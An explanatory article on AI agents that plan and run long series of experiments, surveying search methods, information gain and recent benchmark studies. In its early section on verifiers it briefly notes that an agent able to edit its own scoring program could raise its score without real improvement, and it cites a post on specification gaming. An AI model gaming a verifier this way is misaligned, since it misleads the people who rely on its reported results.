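# Can AI systems plan and carry out long series of their own experiments, and what would that mean for scientific discovery?

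## What does it mean for an AI to plan its own experiments?

In automated experimentation, an AI system takes on a research problem, writes its own tests, runs them and uses the results to decide what to test next. The system is usually an *agent*, a language model that acts over many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or laboratory equipment. Some agents can now do this for days without human help. Most of the work so far is in machine learning, mathematics and software, where an experiment is a program that a computer can run overnight.

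*MLAgentBench* (2023), an early benchmark for language models doing machine-learning research, gives the example of a human researcher working on image classification, who develops a method, runs it, checks its accuracy and revises it. Planning requires more than repeating this cycle. A researcher who plans chooses experiments for what they will reveal, and chooses several before seeing the first result. Running many experiments is therefore weak evidence of planning, since a program that changes settings at random can run thousands.

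### One task, step by step

Suppose someone wants the smallest image classifier that still gets 94% of the pictures right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. "Smallest" means having the fewest parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. This task is hypothetical, but a post on the forum LessWrong, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, describes a similar one in which agents were asked to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 as quickly as possible on a single graphics processor.

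A human supplies a working training program and a network with a million parameters that reaches 94.6% accuracy (all the figures in this example are made up). The agent reads the code, proposes halving the width of the last few layers, edits the file, and starts a training job. Twenty minutes later, a separate program tests the network on pictures held back from training, counts the parameters, and prints 94.2% and 600,000. The change stays. The agent halves the width again and gets 300,000 parameters but only 92.9%, which fails. It opens the training log and finds that accuracy was still climbing when training stopped. The network may have been large enough but needed more training, so the agent trains it for twice as long and gets 94.1%.

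That cycle of proposing a change, testing it, reading the result and choosing the next test is the *experiment loop*. The program that prints the score is the *verifier*. The agent can't edit the verifier, which matters because otherwise it could improve its score without shrinking anything. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) calls such results "evaluator-owned", meaning that a separate evaluator produces them and the agent reads them and uses them to revise its later proposals.

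The *scaffold*, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and rules for continuing. Much of it is mundane. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), a coding agent searches for prediction models that other agents can interpret. Its memory is a spreadsheet file with each model's name, basic idea and scores. If the agent stops, the software sends it the word "Continue", typically until it has done 50 to 200 iterations. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) describes a system that builds medical AI models for clinicians. The system instructs its agent to send all training output to a file, because the agent can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

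Every attempt at the task has a *budget*, a limit on time, money, computation or number of experiments. A *run* is one attempt from the start until the budget runs out, so a single run may include hundreds of training jobs.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, had one agent design an unusual image classifier over about ten weeks and 150 training jobs. Before each job, the agent had to write down its hypothesis and its reasons. If the result beat the current best, the change became the new baseline, and otherwise the agent undid it. This method is called *greedy search*. The agent made the tactical decisions, but the two researchers wrote the research question, the constraints, the template for each experiment and a list of example directions. They also stepped in between phases, for instance to give the agent access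 to the literature.

This makes credit hard to assign. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) points out that research-specific structure in a scaffold can make agents more reliable, but also makes it difficult to separate what the scaffold contributed from what the agent can do. In the classifier example, the clever step was to look at the training log and suspect the training time. If the human's instructions included "check whether training had finished improving", the human deserves most of the credit for that step.

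### Four abilities

A good classifier could come out of four quite different processes, and the finished network won't show which one produced it.

The model might *answer once*, writing a single design from what it learned in training without running any experiments. This may be enough if textbooks already contain a good recipe for a 300,000-parameter model.

An AI system might *retry blindly*, making each attempt without using the results of earlier ones. For example, it might generate a hundred designs, have a verifier score them all, and keep the best. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a model with a 2% chance per attempt has about an 87% chance over a hundred. But a model with practically no chance per attempt gains practically nothing from a hundred of them. Researchers use a version of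 blind retrying called *best-of-N* as a baseline, splitting the budget among N independent runs and keeping the best result.

An agent that *revises after feedback* uses each result to decide what to do next, as when a result of 92.9% led to longer training. How much it can learn depends on how detailed the feedback is. A score alone would have shown only that the smaller network failed, but the agent also had the training log, which suggested why. *Project Auto-World* (2026) similarly distinguishes an evolutionary search from an agent that builds up context over several experiments and can run its own analysis.

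*Planning a series of tests* means deciding in advance which set of results would settle a question. In the classifier task, the agent might schedule four jobs: a small and a large network, each with short and long training. None of the four is likely to set a record, and the large networks can't because they are the wrong size. But together they show whether size or training time is limiting accuracy, which could change the next fifty experiments. An agent that judges every test by its score has no reason to run the large networks. A list of experiments only counts as a plan if early results can change which experiments the agent runs next or the order it runs them in.

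The claim is that revising and planning let a model attempt *manual-style exploration*, in which it tries something, learns from the result and revises the plan, as a human researcher would. "Attempt" is deliberately modest, because an agent can do all of this badly. The claim would fail if best-of-N with the same budget found equally good classifiers, since reading logs and revising hypotheses would then have added nothing.

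### Near-miss ideas and distant ideas

A *near-miss idea* is close to known or already tested work, and either almost reaches the goal or improves only slightly on past results. For example, a researcher might trim another 5% from the width of a layer. A *distant idea* needs several changes at once, or a new framing of the problem, with little visible gain along the way.

Suppose a more compact type of layer would cut the classifier to 100,000 parameters, but works only with a different learning rate and a different way of normalising the signals between layers. Swapping in the layer alone lowers accuracy to 80%, and making either of the other changes alone also lowers it. A greedy search therefore rejects each change and never tests all three together. Safdar and Saadeldin acknowledge that their keep-or-undo rule builds this hill-climbing into the loop. They also had the agent change one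 variable per experiment, which makes each result easy to interpret but a combination of three changes harder to find.

People who write scaffolds know that agents can run out of ideas. The instructions in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* tell an agent in that position to think harder, reread the files, combine "previous near-misses" or try more radical changes to the architecture. It takes experiments to find out whether an agent can act on that advice.

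"Distance" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about the creativity of AI systems. *Distance from the literature* is novelty, or how much an idea differs from published work. *Distance from the agent's first attempt* is how far a run has moved from its starting point. *Distance from the solution* is how far the current state is from one that works, which usually nobody knows until somebody has a solution.

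How much a program differs from its starting code doesn't determine whether it is new to the literature. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the agents start from a stub program that declines to answer and have to build software that identifies which verses of the Quran a person has recited. Any working program differs greatly from the stub, yet it could consist entirely of textbook methods. A one-line change that nobody has published is new to the literature, even though it barely alters the starting code.

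The score doesn't reliably show how close a design is to the solution. If a classifier at 93.9% can't be improved further with its current design, gaining the last tenth of a point may require starting over. The network with the new layer, by contrast, was two edits away from success when it scored 80%.

### Exploration, exploitation and the score

An AI running experiments on a limited budget has to balance what reinforcement learning researchers call exploration and exploitation. Exploitation means continuing in a direction that already works, while exploration means trying something uncertain, mainly for the information. Exploring makes more sense early on, because a surprising result in experiment 10 of 100 can inform the next 90, while one in experiment 99 can inform only the last. An agent that settles too soon on its first success won't find out whether another direction would have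 worked better.

The time and compute each experiment takes change the planning problem a great deal. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) report in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* that FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, drew on the order of a million samples from its language model. In *autoresearch*, a popular experiment loop, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) fixes training at five minutes per experiment, which he estimates allows about 12 experiments an hour and 100 a night. In the Safdar and Saadeldin study, the median substantive job took two and a half hours and the longest took about six days. A search with a million quick attempts can waste many of them as long as it keeps some variety, but with 150 slow ones, somebody has to choose well. Planning should therefore matter most where experiments take the most time and compute,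 but that is also where researchers are least able to repeat a run often enough to measure how much planning helps.

All of this assumes that a score exists. The classifier problem is a *scored task*, a research task whose success a verifier can measure. FunSearch works only on problems of this kind, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe as "easy to evaluate" though typically hard to solve. If small networks confuse cats with dogs more often than large ones do, an agent could instead be asked why. No program can mark the answer. This is an *open-ended task*, a research task with no agreed score, where the researcher must also decide what would count as an answer. The agent has to choose what to measure, which comparisons would be convincing and when to stop.

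The two are harder to separate in practice, because someone first has to turn a scientific problem into a score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studies people using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs against a score. Subject experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the rewards that would steer the system toward valid solutions. A human has often already done the open-ended part before a scored task exists.

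### A short history

The idea of AI planning experiments is much older than language models. DENDRAL, a program from the 1960s, inferred chemical structures from mass-spectrometry data, and later programs rediscovered scientific laws or modelled how a chemist might plan experiments. Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010) recount in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that most of these programs never ran their own experiments. Their robot Adam, commissioned at the end of 2005, ran its own. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to form hypotheses about which genes encode certain enzymes, robot arms grew yeast strains to test them, and the analysis fed back into the model. Adam formed 20 hypotheses and confirmed 12 of them. It also reached one conclusion that its makers judged incorrect, because the model left out a control mechanism that could explain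 the same growth pattern. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes how Adam planned in the strict sense, in that it selected experiments to minimise the total cost of identifying the genes. But it could only form hypotheses of the kind its makers had specified.

Language models loosened that restriction. In FunSearch, published in December 2023, a model wrote variations on earlier programs and an evaluator threw out the ones that failed. It found a larger solution to a well-known problem in combinatorics than anyone had before. The first AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and university partners, followed in August 2024. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that goes from idea to finished paper for less than $15. The pipeline discards ideas too similar to existing literature, lists experiments to run, and re-plans after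 each result for up to five rounds. A later version can write its own starting code and search a tree of possible experiments. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report submitting three of its papers to a conference workshop that accepted 70% of submissions; one scored above the acceptance threshold. They consider it unclear how far AI systems can produce ideas that resemble the great conceptual leaps of science. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that combines the company's Gemini models with automated evaluators (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). AlphaEvolve maintains a population of programs and mutates the better ones (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025), and the user typically supplies the evaluator.

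Karpathy released autoresearch in March 2026, and its simplicity probably explains much of its influence. The agent edits one file, trains a small language model for five minutes, checks one number, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up training. Applied together to a somewhat larger model, the changes sped up its training by 11%. Critics replied that companies had done this for years with AutoML, which uses random variation or evolutionary algorithms to tune models automatically. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from previous experiments and can look things up on the internet. The mechanism does differ, but 20 successes in 700 experiments is a success rate of about 3%, and the figures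 Kahn reports include no blind search with the same budget for comparison.

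## What do iteration and feedback add?

A feedback loop can work better than repeated guessing because it carries information from one attempt to the next. The benefit depends on what the agent records and how it uses that record to choose its next test.

### Four rounds of one task

Suppose a program reads a file of customer records, counts the duplicates and takes 60 seconds. An agent has four test runs in which to make it faster. The agent doesn't know it, but the program spends 5 seconds fetching the file from disk, 35 converting text into numbers and 20 comparing records. (The task and its numbers are invented.)

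Under blind retrying, the agent writes four separate versions of the original program. The first tidies the comparison code and takes 55 seconds. The second miscounts, so the verifier rejects it. The third uses a faster comparison method and takes 45 seconds. The fourth repeats that method because the agent wrote it without seeing the third. The scores are used only at the end, to pick the best version.

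An agent that uses feedback might also start with the faster comparison and get a time of 45 seconds. It then opens the timing report, which lists 40 seconds under "reading" and 5 under "comparing", so it stops working on the comparison. It guesses that the disk is slow and fetches the file in larger blocks, which saves 2 seconds. Even larger blocks save nothing more. The disk is probably not the main cause, so in the last round the agent installs a faster routine for converting text, and the time falls to 33 seconds.

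A planning agent uses its first two rounds to test programs that can't win, since neither counts anything. The first reads and converts the file, which takes 40 seconds. The second reads the file without converting it and takes 5 seconds, so conversion must take 35. If the second program had taken nearly 40 seconds, the agent would have worked on the disk instead. In round three it converts only the columns that the comparison needs, and in round four it adds the faster comparison.

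| Round | Blind retrying | Feedback | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 s | 45 s | no valid score (reads and converts in 40 s) |
| 2 | rejected | 43 s | no valid score (reads only, in 5 s) |
| 3 | 45 s | 43 s | 32 s |
| 4 | 45 s | 33 s | 17 s |

Planning works better here because the example contains one large, hidden source of delay. With only two rounds, the planner would have finished with nothing. If comparing records had taken 55 of the 60 seconds, the obvious first fix would have worked without any diagnosis.

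### How each loop picks its next attempt

*Greedy search*, the keep-or-undo rule in Karpathy's autoresearch, starts every edit from the current best program, though the agent may remember its failures. The search takes little compute and is easy to follow, but it misses combinations like the one with the compact layer in the classifier example. When scores vary from one test to the next, it also tends to keep lucky results, and later edits then have to beat an inflated score.

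*Evolutionary search*, the method behind AlphaEvolve, stores many programs along with their scores. In each round, the software picks some earlier programs, usually favouring good ones, and shows them to a language model. The model writes a variation, the verifier scores it, and the software adds it to the store. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes how FunSearch keeps variety by evolving several separate populations, or "islands", and periodically replacing the weak islands' programs with ones from the surviving islands. AlphaEvolve's program database draws on the same idea. A mediocre program can stay in the store long enough to lead to better ones, and many variations can run in parallel because none has to wait for the last result.

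*Tree search with backtracking* can branch from any program it has tested. The software chooses which program to extend, for example by considering both its score and how rarely the search has tried to build on it. If several edits to that program fail, the search goes back to an earlier one and tries something else. Greedy search also undoes failed edits, but it always returns to the current best program, whereas tree search can return to one that was never the best. But branching uses up the experiment budget quickly. Trying three edits on every program takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 experiments to get four edits deep.

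Smith's own system, The Little Scientist, adds *hypotheses and predictions*. Its test problem is finding DNA motifs, the short patterns that certain proteins bind to. Before writing any code, the agent must state a hypothesis and predict a range for the score. It then writes the program, quickly checks it on four or five datasets, and submits it for full evaluation. In the next iteration, it must reconcile the result with its prediction. In one of Smith's examples, the agent expected a change to raise the score for one protein by 0.01 to 0.02, but the score fell by 0.03, and the agent attributed the drop to a scoring function that penalised long motifs. After a run of failures, a second agent takes over without the history of past experiments. It receives a random challenge to an assumption and an idea from another field, such as how architects analyse load-bearing structures.

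*Bayesian optimisation* uses a statistical model to predict how untested options would score. It suits problems where each test is expensive. Suppose a researcher has trained a network at five learning rates and wants to choose a sixth. Similar learning rates usually give similar results, so the five known scores say a lot about the values close to them and little about values far away. A common model of this kind, the Gaussian process, gives two numbers for every untested option x: a predicted score μ(x), and an uncertainty σ(x) that grows with distance from the options already tested. An *acquisition rule* then combines the two numbers into a single value. One popular rule is the upper confidence bound:

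a(x) = μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

The researcher tests the option with the highest a(x), and β sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose option A is close to the current best, with a predicted accuracy of 94.0% and an uncertainty of 0.1, while option B is far from anything tested so far, with a predicted accuracy of 93.0% and an uncertainty of 0.8. With √β = 2, a(x) is 94.2 for A and 94.6 for B, so the researcher tests B. With √β = 1, it is 94.1 for A and 93.8 for B, so the researcher tests A. If B is tested and scores 92.9%, the model's predicted accuracy and uncertainty both fall for options near B, and the researcher probably tests A next.

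### Does the loop beat blind retrying?

The Little Scientist wrote a motif-finding program, DALE, that ran 11 times faster than the standard tool STREME and scored higher on average across 132 proteins (0.842 against 0.803). The score measures how well a motif separates real binding sequences from decoys, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. At first this looked like a success for the scientific method. A popular account on Techno-Science credits the method, saying that predictions let the system learn from failed trials.

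Smith then tested why the system worked, registering the main comparisons in advance. Ten versions of the loop, all using GLM-4.7 and most lacking some part of the method, each did ten runs of 15 scored iterations on a smaller set of 15 synthetic datasets. For comparison, Smith collected 202 single attempts by agents that never saw a score: 114 with the full system's prompt and 88 with a prompt that left out the scientific method. These averaged 0.76 and 0.78, respectively, but the best of 15 such attempts would average about 0.846 with either prompt. Choosing the best of several attempts therefore raises the score substantially without any learning, so a rising best score during a run is not evidence that the agent is learning.

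Seven of the ten loops failed to beat the best of 15 attempts from the second prompt. The most informative comparisons hold the prompt fixed. With the plain prompt, looping gave 0.846 after 15 iterations, the same as blind retrying. With the full scientific method, looping gave 0.794, well below blind retrying. It also used about 111 million tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes) per run, compared with about 15 million for 15 fresh attempts.

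One loop clearly won, scoring 0.890. Its prompt contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, the baseline program and the last attempt. Smith did not collect single attempts with that prompt, so some of the loop's lead could come from the shorter prompt rather than iteration.

Scores fell within the agents' predicted ranges only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and the ranges did not become more accurate over a run. When the predictions were wrong, they were usually too optimistic. Removing the prediction step did not measurably hurt performance.

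The effect of detailed feedback was less clear. In the plain loop, replacing the results for each dataset with a single overall score lowered the average best result by 0.038 (95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.081). In the full system, the score was higher after the same change, but ten runs per version were too few to distinguish a difference of that size from noise. The plain loop with only an overall score did worse than blind retrying. This may be because, as Smith observed, a model that reads its own past work tends to produce more of the same, whereas blind retrying starts fresh each time.

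The winning loop's lead disappeared on 53 real datasets that the agents hadn't optimised against. Its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the full system's best and 0.876 for the best single attempt. But that single attempt had scored only 0.802 on the synthetic datasets, so a researcher choosing by that score would have passed it over. In one run of the plain loop, the score on real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844, then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept improving its score on the synthetic data. The results show that the model can produce equally good programs with or without a loop, but not that a researcher using either method would have ended up choosing them.

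Smith concludes that automated research amounts to sampling, selecting and remixing what the model learned in training. One model, one problem and 15 iterations are weak evidence for such a broad claim. People have also worked on motif discovery for three decades, so the model had probably already learned many good methods, and blind retrying should work best in that situation.

### Persistence on AutoLab

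Iteration mattered more in a broader test, *AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated 17 models on 36 tasks: 15 in speeding up software, ten puzzles, seven in developing AI models and four in programming graphics processors. Each task starts with a working program that is deliberately far from optimal. The agent has between two and twelve hours to improve it, with no limit on the number of tests it can run in that time. A hidden verifier then scores the final version against the starting program and a human-written reference solution.

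For most speed tasks, a program that takes time m gets the score

s = ½ · log(m_start / m) / log(m_start / m_reference)

with limits at 0 and 1. Matching the reference earns 0.5, and going beyond it earns more. The logarithm means that halving the time is worth the same number of points whether the program is slow or already fast.

Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.68 over three runs per task, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50, GPT-5.4 with 0.36 and Grok 4.20 with 0.35. Newer models have since replaced these. One task asked for a faster version of attention, a core calculation in language models, on an ordinary processor. The starting program took about 750 milliseconds and the reference program took 100. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 18 milliseconds after 44 rounds of feedback over roughly 40 minutes, and scored about 0.93 under the formula. Grok ran the evaluation script once and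 stopped early.

Xu and colleagues conclude that persistence in testing and editing predicts success better than the quality of the first attempt. Their evidence is case studies like this one and a positive correlation between a model's average score and both its number of steps and its running time. They report no statistical model comparing persistence with first-attempt quality. Causation could also run the other way, since a model that keeps finding improvements has more reason to continue. Gemini, the runner-up, doesn't fit the pattern well, with a median of 12 steps against 57 for Claude Opus 4.6.

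Time alone isn't enough either. About a quarter of the runs by the 11 main models (302) scored zero. Some agents ran out of time without submitting anything, and others gave up with hours left. In 9 of its 12 runs on graphics processors, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent so long reasoning that it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out. On the attention task, Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a better program than the one it submitted because it wrongly decided that the program broke the rules.

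Changing the scaffold while keeping the model fixed gives better evidence about cause. Xu and colleagues ran four models in three scaffolds on 25 of the tasks. In one scaffold, the prompt told the agent not to submit its first working version and to continue until it had used a meaningful part of its budget. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64 in that scaffold and 0.21 in a lightweight one. Two weaker models also did best with the persistent prompt, scoring 0.13 and 0.20 higher than in the benchmark's usual scaffold, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower. Xu and colleagues suggest that trial and error helps most when a model is weak at solving the problem in one pass.

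The scaffolds differed in more than persistence, however, and Kimi's runs cost about five times as much in the persistent one ($2.05 against $0.40). AutoLab doesn't compare several short runs with one long run at the same total cost, which would settle the matter. Its repeated runs suggest that the short runs could be competitive, since taking the best of three raises GPT-5.4's score from 0.36 to 0.53 and Kimi's from 0.46 to 0.60.

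Differences in the tasks may explain the apparent conflict between AutoLab and The Little Scientist. A timing report shows which part of a program is slow, so an agent knows what to edit next. A low score on a DNA dataset gives much less indication of what to change. Many AutoLab tasks also leave room for a tenfold improvement or more, which may take several changes that build on each other. Iteration should help most when feedback shows what to change and there is this much room to improve, though neither study varies these conditions directly.

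### Adding a statistical guide

Agents in these loops have to judge for themselves which idea deserves the next test. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, hand that decision to Bayesian optimisation. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can rank options but needs someone to define them first, and it won't invent a new kind of layer. A language model can invent one but is a poor judge of how well it will do. The combined system, called LDM, lets the language model propose a pool of candidates and uses a Gaussian process, updated after every experiment, to choose among them. A setting called η controls how strictly the system follows the acquisition rule:

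probability of choosing candidate i = exp(η·aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(η·aⱼ)

At η = 0, every candidate in the pool has the same chance of being picked. As η grows, the system becomes more likely to pick the candidate with the highest acquisition value.

Yu and colleagues tested LDM on Karpathy's autoresearch task, where the score is the number of bits a small language model needs per byte of unseen text, and lower is better. LDM's language model chose which features of the training program to vary, such as its width or learning rate, and could revise that list when progress stalled. LDM lowered the score from 1.0069 to 0.934. Karpathy's original loop, which had no statistical guide, levelled off at 0.977 after about 255 experiments, so LDM's improvement was 2.4 times as large.

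That ratio probably overstates LDM's advantage. Yu and colleagues also report a loop without the guide that ran for 875 experiments and reached about 0.956. If that loop began from the same point, LDM's advantage falls to about 1.4 times. The main comparison also uses an example trajectory, so luck could explain part of the gap.

The ablations help show which parts of the system improved the search. Removing the acquisition rule made the search worse, and so did keeping the rule but ignoring uncertainty. In the second case, the search did well early but levelled off sooner than with the full system. It also levelled off sooner when the language model couldn't add new features to the list. Scoring 64 candidates before each training run worked better than scoring 16, even though the number of training runs stayed the same.

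Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner test on a second task, designing molecules to bind to the protein KRAS G12D, where they varied only η. Following the acquisition rule more closely generally gave better molecules after 80 evaluations. The agent without a guide can also read its past results, so the gain comes from using them better.

The guide can only choose among the candidates it is given. In a third task, designing part of an antibody, the language model wrote poor sequences, and LDM, which chose among them, did only slightly better than the language model alone. LDM did much better when the language model described a region to search and other software generated many candidates there. That version roughly matched AntBO, a specialised Bayesian method. All three tasks used computer evaluations, so none of them tested how the system handles the delays and errors of laboratory work.

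An acquisition rule can also choose experiments that separate rival hypotheses, rather than ones likely to score highly. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) takes this approach and reports recovering the true mechanism more often and with fewer experiments than earlier methods. Its results still depend on the language model proposing good hypotheses.

### Training agents to explore first

Instead of adding a guide, developers can try to change the agent's habits. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) study what they call premature exploitation, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting acts on what it learned in training before finding out how the setting works. They blame the usual reward, which gives points only for finishing tasks and so does little to encourage gathering information that might help later.

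They measure exploration separately. For each environment, they list facts that a good explorer should discover, such as which places it can reach or what an object does, and an agent's coverage is the share of those facts it finds. The environments are text-based simulations of household chores, science experiments and crafting with hidden recipes. When given up to 100 steps and no task, agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few places.

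The proposed training alternates between ordinary tasks and pure exploration. In the exploration rounds, the agent makes several attempts, and the training reinforces those with above-average coverage. If four attempts find 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% of the list, the training makes the last more likely and the first less likely. Once deployed, the agent explores for a fixed number of steps and writes a summary of what it found before it receives its task.

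Ye and colleagues found that this training improved both coverage and success on later tasks. To check that the exploration was useful, they also gave notes from different explorers to one fixed agent, the small model Qwen3-4B, and measured how much its success rate changed. This test separates the value of the information from the explorer's skill at the task. Neither AutoLab nor The Little Scientist separates the two.

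The method would be hard to apply to research because its reward depends on a list of things worth discovering. The designers of a simulated kitchen can write that list because they know what the kitchen contains. For a new scientific problem, writing it would require much of the knowledge that the experiments are meant to produce.

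## Can agents choose informative experiments?

A researcher can judge an experiment in advance, even without a list of things worth discovering, by working out how much each possible result would narrow down the explanations. The average narrowing is the experiment's *expected information gain*. Unlike a score, it can be used to credit a well-chosen test whatever the result.

### Measuring what a test will teach

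*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) traces the measure to work that the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1956. For an unknown explanation θ, an experiment x and its result y, the formula is

EIG(x) = H(θ) − E_y[H(θ | x, y)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of explanation i. The first term is the uncertainty before the experiment, and the second is the uncertainty left afterwards, averaged over the possible results. Entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely explanations, 1 bit for two, and 0 bits when one explanation is certain.

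Suppose a neural network learns badly, and the cause is exactly one of four equally likely faults: wrong labels, badly scaled images, a learning rate that is too high, or too little training. A researcher could train the same network on a dataset that has always worked. If the network learns well, the fault is in the original data; otherwise, it is in the training settings. Either result rules out two of the four faults, so the test yields 1 bit of information.

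Doubling the training time separates one fault from the other three. The network has a 25% chance of improving, which would identify the fault. Otherwise three faults remain possible, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the test yields 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits of information. Rerunning the original program with a different random seed would give the same poor result under all four faults, so it would yield no information.

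The most informative test can't solve the problem, as in the duplicate-counting task, but doubling the training time has a one in four chance of solving it.

Errors quickly reduce the value of a test. If the dataset test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, then after a good result the two data faults have a probability of 45% each and the other two have 5% each. The information gained falls from 1 bit to 0.53. Repeating the same test adds only about 0.21 bits, but a test with the same error rate would add 0.53 if it split the faults into different pairs.

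The calculation requires a list of explanations and a list of possible tests, and real problems rarely come with either. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a partial solution for the game of 20 Questions. A language model proposes up to 15 questions that should split the remaining animals roughly in half, and software estimates the information gain of each. As with LDM, the software depends on the candidates the model proposes.

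### Puzzles with a known answer

An evaluator who knows the true explanation can score an agent's choice of tests as well as its conclusion. For this purpose, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built ten simulated scientific settings in *BoxingGym*, each a probability model that the agent has to discover. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which reuses seven of them, the agent chooses up to ten experiments, and the evaluator compares their information gain with that of the best of 100 random designs. The agent also has to explain its findings well enough to improve a second agent's predictions. Every approach Gandhi and colleagues tried struggled with both parts.

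Newer models do better. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro identified hidden mechanisms more accurately than two automatic baselines. One spread its experiments evenly over the available settings, and the other used Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation is usually used to find high outcomes rather than to explain them, so it may be an easy baseline to beat here. A program that calculated expected information gain did best, though it could simulate experiments before choosing one.

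In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) compared adults with language models on a smaller puzzle. Participants had four objects and a machine that lights up when the right ones are on it. Any one of the right objects is enough under an "or" rule, but an "and" rule requires all of them. With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, there are 32 possible explanations, or 5 bits of uncertainty. Adults and models chose their own tests and decided when to stop. To succeed, they had to name both the right objects and the rule.

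| | "Or" rule | "And" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

"And" rules are harder because testing objects one at a time reveals little. Those tests find all the right objects under an "or" rule, but under an "and" rule with two right objects the machine stays off every time, and the agent has to try combinations. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier work in which agents reliably found "or" rules and failed on "and" rules. The weaker models in the table still fit that pattern, but GPT-5 doesn't.

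Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on "and" rules. But the top performers were by definition the participants who answered everything correctly, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. GPT-5 did better than ordinary adults under both rules. In its successful "and" runs, it needed about as many tests as successful adults (10.4 on average, compared with 11.2), but more than the six top performers (8.5).

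Some of the difference between models may come from how many experiments they run before proposing an answer. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) includes a test in which agents had to work out the hidden rules of an "alien market". GPT-5 did best, but it also ran far more experiments than the other models, which made a few observations and then proposed rules that fitted them.

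### Causal Discovery Bench

Those puzzles are small, and the machine never gives a wrong reading. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds noise, a budget and misleading evidence. A simulator generates a population in which some variables influence an outcome Y. The agent must find the variables that affect Y directly and estimate the size of each effect. The variables' names are random strings, so the agent can't use general knowledge to guess that, say, price affects sales.

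The agent can buy cheap observations or more expensive experiments. In an experiment, it picks one or more variables and sets them to different values in two random groups. The price of an observation or experiment depends on how many individuals it includes.

The main trap is mistaking an indirect cause for a direct one. Suppose each unit of A adds 2 to B, each unit of B adds 3 to Y, and A has no other effect on Y. An agent that raises A by one unit and leaves everything else alone will see Y rise by 6, and may report A as a direct cause. If it holds B fixed while changing A, Y doesn't change. Liu and colleagues call this second test a *controlled experiment*. The first test, even with a larger increase in A, has almost no information gain about whether A acts directly, because Y could rise under either explanation.

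Liu and colleagues also wrote a simple statistical procedure as a reference. It screens the variables using observations that take up little of the budget, runs one controlled experiment on each candidate, and applies a standard significance test. It found exactly the right causes in 299 of 300 trials on the default budget, and in 60 of 300 on a fifth of that budget. The default budget is therefore ample for any agent that knows the textbook method.

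Many agents apparently ran few or no controlled experiments. When six models worked on the same 15 problems, two did about ten in each run and the other four did at most one. Price and brand were poor predictors of success. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller and faster type of model, found exactly the right causes 93% of the time, and on a harder set it scored 91% against 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The two weakest models gathered enough evidence to settle only 2% and 5% of the candidate relationships, yet gave the exact answer in 13% and 33% of runs, so scoring only the final answer would have rewarded guessing.

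To find out where agents go wrong, Liu and colleagues supplied data to one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. It named the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when the data came from controlled experiments, but in only 9 of 15 when the data came from uncontrolled ones, even though it could have obtained better data. In another test, they showed it the full causal structure and asked only for the size of each effect, and it didn't run a controlled experiment in any of 15 runs.

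Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of errors across all the models to the choice of experiments rather than to their interpretation. That figure is partly a result of how errors are counted. An agent that never tests a variable has no result to misread, so any error about that variable counts as a missing test. An agent that reaches a conclusion about a variable by analysing observations also counts as never having tested it. The comparison between 14 and 9 is smaller but more convincing, because only the quality of the evidence changed.

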